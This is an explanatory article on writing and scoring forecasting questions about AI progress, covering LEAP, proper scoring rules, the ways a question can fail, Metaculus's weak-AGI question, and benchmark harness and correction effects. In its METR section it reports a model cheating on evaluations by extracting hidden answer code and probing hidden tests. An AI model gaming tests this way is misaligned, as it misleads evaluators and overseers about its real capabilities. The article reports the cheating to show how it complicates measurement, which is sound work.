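# Designing forecasting questions about AI progress, and what questions that extrapolate trends can show

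## What is a forecasting question on AI progress, and how is the answer scored?

AI forecasting means making dated predictions about AI that other people can check later. The predictions cover what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, how much money and electricity they will require, and what harm they may cause. Researchers collect predictions from AI specialists, people who have forecast well in other fields, and the general public. People make many bold claims about AI, but they rarely state what would prove those claims wrong.

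A forecasting question is a question about the future with a stated deadline and method for deciding the answer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that early surveys of AI researchers mostly measured the range of opinion, and only later ones moved towards milestones that somebody could check. Their own programme, LEAP, began in June 2025 under the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies. It puts new questions to the same large panel roughly every month.

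### From a claim to a question

Two people who disagree about whether AI will soon be good at research mathematics can watch the same five years of events and both think they were right. This can happen because they never agreed on when "soon" ends, which systems count, how much human help is allowed, or what being good at research means.

LEAP contains two questions that each make part of this claim precise. One uses FrontierMath, a benchmark, or fixed collection of tasks on which people score AI systems. It contains hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Panellists forecast the highest percentage that any AI model would achieve by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. They also saw a starting value of 19%, the best score as of April 2025. The resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding the answer. Under these rules, the institute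 will take the result from Epoch AI, the organisation that built the benchmark, which makes Epoch the resolution source. If Epoch's reports are missing, the institute will decide with at least three outside experts. The criteria exclude a harder fourth tier of problems that Epoch was then adding.

The other question uses the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved one of them by July 2025. Panellists gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, another by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Because people could disagree about what "substantially assist" means, the criteria leave that judgment to five mathematicians in the relevant field. A majority must agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to exist without the AI. If the Clay Institute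 has not credibly reported a solution, the answer is no.

The rules for scoring a question can affect a forecast more than the difficulty of the mathematics. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. To be accepted by December 2027, a solution had to be in print by the end of 2025. For the one problem that mathematicians have solved, seven years passed between publication and the Clay Institute's announcement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who is also a co-author of the LEAP paper, explains that this rule lowered his forecast for 2027 to 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% mostly reflects how long the prize process takes, so it doesn't show that Mayland is sceptical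 about AI.

### Probabilities, quantiles and dates

Forecasters commonly answer in one of three formats. For a yes-or-no question, such as the Millennium Prize question, they give a probability.

When a question asks about a quantity, forecasters give quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below. LEAP typically collects the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. A panellist who answers 60, 75 and 85 for the FrontierMath score in 2031 thinks there is a 50% chance that the score will be below 75, and a 50% chance that it will be between 60 and 85.

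A question in the date format names an event and asks for the year by which there is a 50% chance that it will have happened. In principle this carries the same information as a series of probabilities. Mayland's 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 are two points on a rising curve that crosses 50% somewhere in the early 2030s. But a date question has to allow for the answer "never", and a forecaster whose median is 2045 may wait a long time for a score. LEAP mostly uses fixed deadlines, which let forecasts be scored as each deadline passes.

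LEAP also asks for some single-number estimates, such as the percentage of its own experts who will agree at the end of 2030 that hallucination (the confident production of false information) is still a serious limitation of AI. No outside dataset contains the answer, so it will come from a later vote by the panel, as will the answer to a disputed question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

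### Scoring a probability

The most common measure of error for probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some authors add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure, so it pays to check before comparing two publications.)

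The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes the negative of its natural logarithm. Lower is again better in this form. The two measures treat a modest error similarly and a confident error very differently:

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event fails |
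|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 98% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

If a forecaster gives an event a 99.9% probability instead of 98% and it doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is barely larger, but the logarithmic penalty rises by three points. At 100%, the logarithmic penalty would be infinite. This is a reason to prefer the logarithmic score if the difference between "very unlikely" and "practically impossible" matters, and to prefer the Brier score if one bad forecast shouldn't outweigh a hundred good ones.

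Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster has no control over the term p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only when q equals p. Scoring by absolute error instead would encourage tournament participants to exaggerate. Someone who believes the probability is 70% has an expected error of 0.42 if they report 70%, but only 0.30 if they report 100%.

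Quantile forecasts need a different rule. For a quantile at level t, LEAP's penalty is the size of the error multiplied by t if the forecast is too low, or by 1 − t if it is too high. If the true figure is 90 for the panellist who gave 60, 75 and 85 on FrontierMath, the penalties are 0.25 × 30, 0.5 × 15 and 0.75 × 5, for a total of 18.75. If the true figure is 70, the total is 8.75. Being too low is weighted most heavily for the 75% quantile because the forecaster claimed that the outcome would probably fall below it. This rule is also proper, as is the squared error that LEAP uses for single-number estimates.

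### Skill, and why one outcome cannot show it

A Brier score of 0.04 sounds good, but on an easy question everybody gets 0.04. The skill score therefore compares the forecaster with a baseline:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

The skill score gives the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removed. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.04, and a baseline of 60% has a squared error of 0.16. The skill score is then 1 − 0.04/0.16, or 0.75. A score of zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse.

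A forecast's skill score depends on the baseline in the denominator. Against a baseline of 50% the same forecast has a skill of 0.84, and against one of 75% it has 0.36. In work on AI, the natural choice is a naive baseline, a forecast made by a simple rule, either "no change" or "the recent trend continues". For FrontierMath, "no change" would mean forecasting 19% at every date, which almost anyone could beat.

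The worked example can also mislead because it rests on one event. Suppose the true chance was 70%. Then the forecaster who said 80% and the baseline of 60% were equally wrong, by ten percentage points each. Over many such events, both would average a Brier score of 0.22, so the forecaster's skill would be zero. On a single event, however, the calculated skill is 0.75 if the event happens and −0.78 if it does not, and neither is an accurate measure of the forecaster's skill.

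Nobody can tell from one outcome whether a forecast of 70% was right. If the event happens, that fits 70%, but it fits 90% better and 99% better still. If it doesn't happen, that also fits, since someone who says 70% expects the event not to happen three times in ten. The test is whether, among all the events to which a forecaster gave 70%, about 70% occurred. With ten such events, anywhere from six to eight occurring would be unremarkable. It takes roughly a hundred questions to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time. This is why *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov et al., 2023) defines skill as consistently strong performance relative to others across many questions, which leaves less room for luck.

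A hundred questions is also an optimistic figure for AI, because it assumes the questions are independent. One unexpectedly strong model could raise the answers to a dozen benchmark questions at once, and a forecaster who expected fast progress for a bad reason would score well on all of them. LEAP asks five or six questions a month, or about 60 to 70 a year, and many of those resolve in 2030 or later.

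### What forecasters stand to gain

A proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares about the score, and how far they do depends on the setting.

In an ordinary survey, respondents receive a flat fee or nothing, so they lose nothing by answering in thirty seconds or by using their answer to express hope or alarm. Most earlier surveys of AI researchers worked this way.

A tournament scores forecasts and ranks the people who made them. Ranking gives people a reason to try, but it also brings back some of the temptation to misreport their beliefs that the proper score removed. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) points out that organisers rarely pay forecasters in direct proportion to a proper score outside experimental laboratories, and that most real settings are competitions. For example, a tournament might have ten independent questions,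 each with a true chance of 70%, and one prize for first place among a thousand entrants. An honest entrant says 70% every time and can't do better than 0.09 on any question. An entrant who says 100% every time will usually do badly but has a nearly 3% chance of a perfect score, and in a field that size someone who gambles like this will probably win.

A forecaster can also do well without knowing anything about the question, by copying other people's forecasts. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, illustrates its tournament scoring with a bot that submits the median of everyone else's forecasts. In the example, the platform hides that median for the first two days, so the bot has nothing to submit until the third.

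In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if the event happens. A trader who believes the probability is 70% and sees a price of 55 cents can expect to gain 15 cents by buying, which pushes the price towards the trader's belief. Somebody who agrees with the price has nothing to gain by trading, so the market never records their view or their reasons. Long deadlines are also awkward, because a contract on 2040 ties up money until then. A market can itself be built on a scoring rule. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) compared polls of forecasting teams with a market that used the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which an automated dealer sets prices so that a trader's profit equals the amount by which the trade improves the logarithmic score.

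LEAP recruits forecasters like a survey but rewards them partly like a tournament. It offers experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, and members of the public $8 a survey. The institute will also award prizes for accuracy, based on proper scores adjusted for the difficulty of each question, though Murphy and colleagues leave the exact formula for later. Panellists must also explain their forecasts in writing, and the best explanations win prizes (ten of $200 each in the first round). Human and AI judges choose the winners by criteria that the institute keeps secret so that panellists can't tailor their explanations to them. Until the questions about 2040 resolve, only the written explanations for those forecasts can be assessed.

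### Whose forecasts

The institute chose LEAP's domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, not for any forecasting record. The 339 who completed at least one of the first three surveys include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, or did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. The superforecasters' record is mostly in geopolitics, so it may not carry over to AI. The median time spent per survey was 90 minutes for superforecasters, 44 for experts and 29 for the public.

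The institute usually combines each group's answers into a single aggregate forecast, most often the median. A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, and Murphy and colleagues note that it performs well against more elaborate ways of combining forecasts. When panellists divide 100% among several scenarios, the institute uses averages instead, because medians need not add up to 100%. An aggregate doesn't show how widely the forecasts vary. For example, the experts' median probability of an AI-assisted solution to a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

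An aggregate forecast also depends on who replies. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in risks from AI, made up 14% of those LEAP invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. The institute reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and its main results hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can only correct for recorded traits.

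*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists three persistent weaknesses of expert surveys: selection bias, framing effects and anchoring (the pull of whatever number a respondent sees first). It credits LEAP's design with a partial remedy, because surveying the same people again lets researchers follow individual changes of mind and perhaps separate real updating from noise. LEAP plans to repeat its recurring questions once a year, and it ran its ninth survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The comparison works only if the same people stay, and the number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second, and by 4% between the second and the third.

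## How do questions about AI fail to measure what they were written to measure?

A proper scoring rule and a stable panel are of little use if a question doesn't measure what its writer intended. In 2019, a group of forecasters who had spent about a year on AI questions, many of them for Metaculus, released an open database of 76 questions about AI progress, along with a list of ways such questions go wrong. They found that most earlier public attempts failed in several of these ways, as did many of their own. They regarded turning vague concerns into checkable questions as an unsolved problem.

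### Six ways for a question to fail

The simplest failure is ambiguity. Terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, very roughly an AI that can do whatever people can) or "hardcoded knowledge" mean different things to different readers, so two forecasters can give different probabilities without disagreeing about the future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock suggests imagining asking a clairvoyant the question. If she would have to ask what you meant, the question is still too ambiguous.

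A question with clear terms can still fail to cover some cases, which the group called underspecification. Suppose a question resolves yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. These criteria don't cover an article that finds the software better than people at transcribing HR meetings but worse at almost everything else.

Spurious resolution is harder to catch, because the clairvoyant would have no trouble answering. For example, if the United States had taken over General Motors to save its car factories, a question on whether a government would nationalise an AI lab by 2024 would technically have resolved yes, since GM had a division for research on self-driving cars.

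The group used the term "trivial pathways" for cases where something unrelated to the subject decides the answer. One of their examples asks when there will be a superhuman Angry Birds agent that uses no hardcoded knowledge. Players of the game fire birds at structures and have to predict what will fall over, so progress on it might indicate how well AI handles physics. But the yearly Angry Birds competition attracted little interest, and performance had declined over the years. The date depended on whether anybody with enough money and competence would try to build such an agent. Another example asks how much practice the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 would need in 2020. A forecaster could answer by guessing whether OpenAI would build another player, without considering how difficult the game is.

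A question can also fail because its threshold is badly chosen. A question about when AI could do 100% of jobs may have a very different answer from one about 99.999% of jobs, because a few odd occupations (the group's example is underwater basket weaving) might be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. Nobody learns anything from asking whether global investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion in 2021, but forecasters might have disagreed about a threshold between $30 billion and $1 trillion.

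Finally, some questions reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule. If the question is whether the world will end in 2024, forecasters do best by answering 1% whatever they believe, because nobody will be around to collect the reward for a higher number.

### Dafoe's test of an indicator

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a test that covers several of these failures at once. Let E be the important event, or its near occurrence, and let Y be the outcome in which the question's target is reached. A good indicator has

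P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1 and P(Y | E) ≈ 1

The target should almost always come true when the event happens, and almost never otherwise. It is a false alarm if the target comes true without the event, and a miss if the event happens but the target doesn't come true.

A question can be nearly free of false alarms and still produce many misses, as with a question about superhuman play at Angry Birds. An agent probably can't become superhuman at the game without being good at some kind of physical prediction, but AI could be excellent at physical prediction for years without anyone entering it in the competition.

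The opposite problem appears in *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned. One question asks when Google will release a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. A model that reasons better than GPT-4 would very likely score higher, so misses would be rare. But the list includes a warning that GPT-4's training data may have contained the exam questions or close variants. If it did, comparing a model's score with GPT-4's wouldn't show which reasons better, and false alarms would be likely.

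The two kinds of error make different answers informative. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% belief that the event will have happened by the deadline. The conditional probabilities below are invented, to show the arithmetic:

| Question | P(not Y given not E) | P(Y given E) | Belief in E after "yes" | Belief in E after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms, many misses | 0.95 | 0.50 | 81% | 18% |
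| Many false alarms, few misses | 0.50 | 0.95 | 45% | 4% |

An Angry Birds type of question gives strong evidence about AI progress if it resolves "yes", but only weak evidence if it resolves "no". When such a question stays open for years, that doesn't show that AI is progressing slowly.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

One of the most-watched AI forecasts has this problem. In August 2025 nearly 1,700 people had answered Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). An early version had a grander title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, and defined such a system by four tests that a typical college-educated person should pass easily:

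| Test | Requirement | Who would have to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, with judges who try to tell machine from human | Somebody would have to organise a contest |
| Common sense | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Any developer, cheaply |
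| Mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths section, from images of the pages | Any developer, cheaply |
| Video game | Learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | A team willing to spend time on a 1980s game |

One system must do all of this, and it must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe the game while it plays. The early version also excluded systems that had trained on ten or more SAT exams. Metaculus later dropped that condition, which outsiders could hardly have checked.

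The conversation test and the video game could both stay unmet because nobody runs them. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, last took place in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the conversation test the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the system fail. Metaculus's administrators also interpreted the test strictly, concluding that it needs reasonably well-informed judges because judges in earlier contests had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots. Companies have little commercial reason to train a chatbot to pass as human.

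The evidence on Montezuma's Revenge is thin. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on seven Atari games that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model correctly worked out that it should fetch the key but consistently failed to do it. Later models may do much better, but existing tests don't settle whether they do. *AtariBench* (2026) compares models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 20 Atari games, but it gives each model ten 30-second runs per game, a total of five minutes, while the Metaculus question allows 100 hours.

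The question can also resolve if a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that the system could meet the criteria. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing would vote. But a developer would still need enough interest in a 1980s video game to make the statement. Some forecasters took these details into account. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market that pointed to the Metaculus question, one trader bet on "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

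False alarms are possible too. Somebody could train an existing language model further on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and this one game. It would arguably count as unified because the same network would do everything, but few people would call it generally intelligent. This seems less likely than a miss, because it would take a deliberate effort to build a system with no obvious demand.

### How to read a moving median

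In 2023 the community's median date was January 2026, according to The Decoder, and about a year before that it had been October 2042. January 2026 passed, and the question stayed open. The median then changed as follows, with the dates between which the middle half of the probability lay:

| Date of forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 |
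| 30 October 2025 | – | 17 October 2027 | – |
| 20 June 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 23 June 2028 | March 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |

A median date moves later whenever time passes and the event doesn't happen, so the median's move of 14 months between August 2025 and June 2026 doesn't show that forecasters became more pessimistic about AI. If the August probability is spread evenly between the quartiles, about 34% of it lay before 20 June 2026. A forecaster who had since learned only that no system had qualified would remove that 34% and scale up the rest. Their new median would be the old 67th percentile, around the middle of 2029, or somewhat earlier if the probability thins out towards 2030. The actual median in June was 2028, so this rough calculation suggests that forecasters became slightly more optimistic, if anything.

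Metaculus has a companion question about "general AI", with a more demanding definition, and its history fits this reading. According to Metaculus, its median moved four months earlier between October 2025 and June 2026, from June 2033 to February 2033. The median for the weaker system moved eight months later in that time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes AI experts returning from longer timelines to shorter ones during roughly the same period. General pessimism about AI progress is therefore an unlikely explanation for the delay, which affected only the weaker system.

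By late October 2026, both Metaculus medians had moved earlier, to September 2027 and November 2030. This is better evidence that people changed their minds, because the passage of time tends to move the medians later, but it doesn't show what they changed their minds about. They may expect more capable systems, or they may think somebody will finally run the tests or Metaculus will interpret the criteria more generously. New people may also have joined.

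In October 2026, the lower quartile of the forecasts was a date one month in the past. The question resolves to the day when anyone, including the developer, first publicly describes a qualifying system, even if the system is judged to qualify only later. Some of the probability on past dates may therefore reflect the chance that an existing system will qualify. Some may also come from people who forecast long ago and never returned to the site, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

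Forecasters' explanations don't help much. In October 2025, the two most popular "key factors" on the question's page were a Chinese war over Taiwan and a joke about an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

### Which systems count

A question about AI needs a rule for which models count. A company can have a model that anyone can use, one that only chosen customers can use, or one that it keeps internal.

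Forecasters might be asked to predict the best score by any AI model on some test before the end of 2026. A company could train a model that would hold the record, but decide after internal safety tests not to release it. If only released models count, a forecaster who predicted AI's abilities correctly gets a bad score because of the company's safety decision. If any publicly described model counts, which is the Metaculus rule, the answer depends on whether the company publishes the result. If all models count, the question is closest to what people usually want to know about capabilities, but outsiders can't resolve it.

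*Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* tries to include hidden models by asking forecasters to suppose that Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI has developed a model that "would – if tested" meet OpenAI's "critical" threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. With this wording, a model counts even if the company doesn't release or test it. But somebody must then decide how an untested model would have performed, probably without access to it.

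Whether a question should ask about released models or internal ones depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know when AI will affect jobs should ask about models that people can buy. A question about internal models is more useful to someone worried about an accident inside a laboratory, though they may have to accept that it resolves late and on incomplete evidence. If there is room for both versions, the difference between the forecasts shows how long people expect companies to hold models back.

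Spending matters in a similar way. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, the attempts are independent, and the model can check its own answers. With ten attempts it solves the problem 89% of the time, at up to ten times the cost. A question that doesn't limit attempts or money therefore partly measures how much somebody will pay for a record. Some questions in *AI safety forecasting questions* deal with this by counting only the first attempt. The 2019 group's question about automating jobs allows the AI to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the employee. That limit is reasonable for a question about what is technically possible, but nobody would replace a worker at that price.

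Help from people can also decide the result. In hobbyists' experiments with the game Pokémon Crystal, GPT-5.1 finished in 108 hours and Gemini 3 Pro in about 424.5. But a model's harness, the software that gives it tools and memory, can make a game much easier, and nobody had run full playthroughs of all the leading models in the same harness because of the time and expense. A question about the fastest completion would therefore partly measure the harness builder's skill. The requirement that a system play Montezuma's Revenge from the screen with standard controls rules out some of this help.

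Companies also choose which scores to publish and the conditions under which they run the tests. A question can avoid this by requiring an independent result, but that may delay the answer by months, and it makes the answer depend on whether anyone independent runs the test at all. A sensible compromise is to accept a company's figure provisionally and replace it if an independent result appears within a stated period.

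### Repairs and what they cost

Fallback clauses are the usual defence against trivial pathways. One question in the 2019 database was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. The exam came from a DeepMind paper, and there was an obvious risk that nobody would try it again. The question could therefore resolve "yes" in any of three ways: a credible report of such a score, a judgment by a council of experts that it was 95% likely a competent lab could build such a model if it tried, or a result on another benchmark that the council was 95% confident was equally impressive.

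The group rated this question's robustness as high, and it does solve the Angry Birds problem, but fallbacks create other problems. A council that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" must still answer "no", so thin evidence favours "no". Each extra route to "yes" also adds a way for the question to resolve "yes" wrongly. The group admitted that it had no good way to deal with models that top a benchmark because they fit it especially well, in which case the best score exaggerates progress.

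A council can also settle questions that otherwise couldn't be answered. *AI safety forecasting questions* uses a "resolution council" for questions such as how much the Chinese government will have spent on training AI between 2024 and 2040. There may never be a reliable official figure, so the council would give its best estimate. This takes experts' time many years later, when enthusiasm for the question has faded, and forecasters have to predict the council's estimate, which may differ from the actual spending. People may not trust the judges either. Another participant in the play-money market refused to bet because the outcome depended on agreement among "industry experts", whom they considered biased.

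An easier check is trial resolution, in which the writer applies the criteria to past cases and sees whether the answers make sense. *AI safety forecasting questions* does this for its definition of automating labour, which compares the human hours needed to produce the same kind of output in two different years. For secretarial work in 1960, much of which disappeared when people stopped dictating letters and began typing their own emails, the definition gives perhaps 95% automation, which seems about right.

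Other past cases exposed problems with defining automated labour. Most people once worked in agriculture, so by one measure machines had automated more than 99% of labour long ago. The definition therefore needs a fixed starting year (the list uses 2023). It also needs a rule for close substitutes, because ordering screens at McDonald's replace most of what a waiter does but not the personal attention. Even with these fixes, resolving such a question may take a small research project. Past cases also can't reveal problems that haven't occurred yet, such as a company shelving a record-breaking model.

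The newest remedy is to have AI systems check the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions with deadlines in late 2025, starting from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Other agents graded each draft, and the pipeline kept only questions rated "great" for quality, "great" for freedom from ambiguity, and "very certainly yes" for whether an agent could resolve them. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of those drafted.

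An expert forecaster carefully resolved a random 100 of the questions produced by Bosse and colleagues' pipeline and found three that nobody could fairly answer. In two cases the named resolution source didn't publish the required data, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the pipeline's questions are bad, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. They compare this with about 8% of questions on Metaculus and conclude that their pipeline matches or exceeds human writers. Because the interval includes 8%, the sample supports at most the claim that the pipeline matches them. Metaculus's questions may also have been harder to write.

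Other experts judged the questions more harshly. They rated 149 that had passed every automated check and rejected about a quarter of them, 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting.

The pipeline also resolved its own questions, with an estimated error rate of 4.9%. It found only one of the three bad questions in the sample of 100. Automation is appealing because human resolution took 13 minutes per question on average, which would be about 325 hours for the full set.

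These figures may not carry over to questions about AI. Bosse and colleagues sorted the questions into twelve subject categories, none of which was AI. The main topics were regulation, economics, diplomacy, court cases, sport and the weather. The agents also mainly checked whether a question was clear, answerable and hard enough to reward research, not whether its answer would be a good indicator of anything else. The Angry Birds question might well have passed, because it had a precise deadline and a named competition.

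## What happens when the benchmark behind a question changes or runs out?

A question that passes every check when it opens can still change its meaning later. LEAP's question about FrontierMath runs until 2031 and will be settled by Epoch AI's results. Before then, Epoch AI could correct errors in the benchmark's problems, test models under different conditions or stop testing. During 2026, several of the benchmarks that forecasters rely on most changed in one of these ways or became too easy to distinguish between the best models.

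### One model with twelve scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and reach that goal in few moves. People can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two official scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, because it was tested with two different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

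ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness, and its twelve scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. With the effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than its best result in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

Other models show the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for the older GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two settings, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. With them, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Strands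 Agents was measuring its own product, so its figure is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's.

The hypothetical question "Will any model score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by 31 December 2026?" has a deadline, a threshold and a well-known benchmark, but its answer depends on details that it leaves out.

| What the criteria accept | Result that decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official scores, either harness | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | Yes |
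| ARC Prize's official scores, Standard harness only | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | No, unless another model reaches 80% |
| Any public claim, any harness | Claude Opus 5, 99.95% | Yes, even with a weaker model |
| Official scores from runs costing at most $10,000 | GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332 | No, unless a cheaper run reaches 80% |

A forecaster who gave this question 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49 if it resolved "yes" and 0.09 if it resolved "no", even though their belief about the models would be the same in both cases. Someone writing the question in the spring could easily have named "the official leaderboard" as the resolution source and thought that was precise. ARC Prize didn't announce that it would report both harnesses from then on until it published Astra's results.

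Press reports are a poor substitute for the leaderboard. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. (TNW, a technology news site, admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.) Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer model had reached 100%. Under the "Standard harness only" criteria, that would settle the invented question only if the run used the Standard harness, so a resolver would have to check the label on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

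### Does cheating count?

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, which it calls the model's time horizon. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled human. For a 50% time horizon, METR runs a model on more than 100 software tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result depends on what METR counts as a success.

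METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built its intermediate submissions so that they revealed information about the hidden tests. Depending on how METR treats these attempts, the time horizon is:

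| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ so much because the cheating affected the tasks that mattered most. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures probably understates what Sol can do, since it might have been able to solve the tasks properly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, though it believed from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

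A question asking whether METR will report a 50% time horizon above 24 hours would resolve "no" on Sol's result under the usual rule and "yes" under the other two. The criteria should name the rule and cover the case where METR publishes a number but says in the same post that it doesn't endorse it. Even then, the measurement wouldn't be fully stable, because METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat.

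Publication can also depend on the company being tested. Under a confidentiality agreement, METR needed OpenAI to review and approve its post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review, but a question that relies on such a report needs a fallback in case the company blocks it.

### Errors in the tests

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later Epoch released a corrected version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes:

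| Part of FrontierMath | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch changed or removed 147 of 350 FrontierMath problems, or 42%. The correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts as collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It would therefore probably have had little effect on a question about which company's model will lead, but it made a question about whether scores will reach a threshold easier to resolve "yes" without any change in the models.

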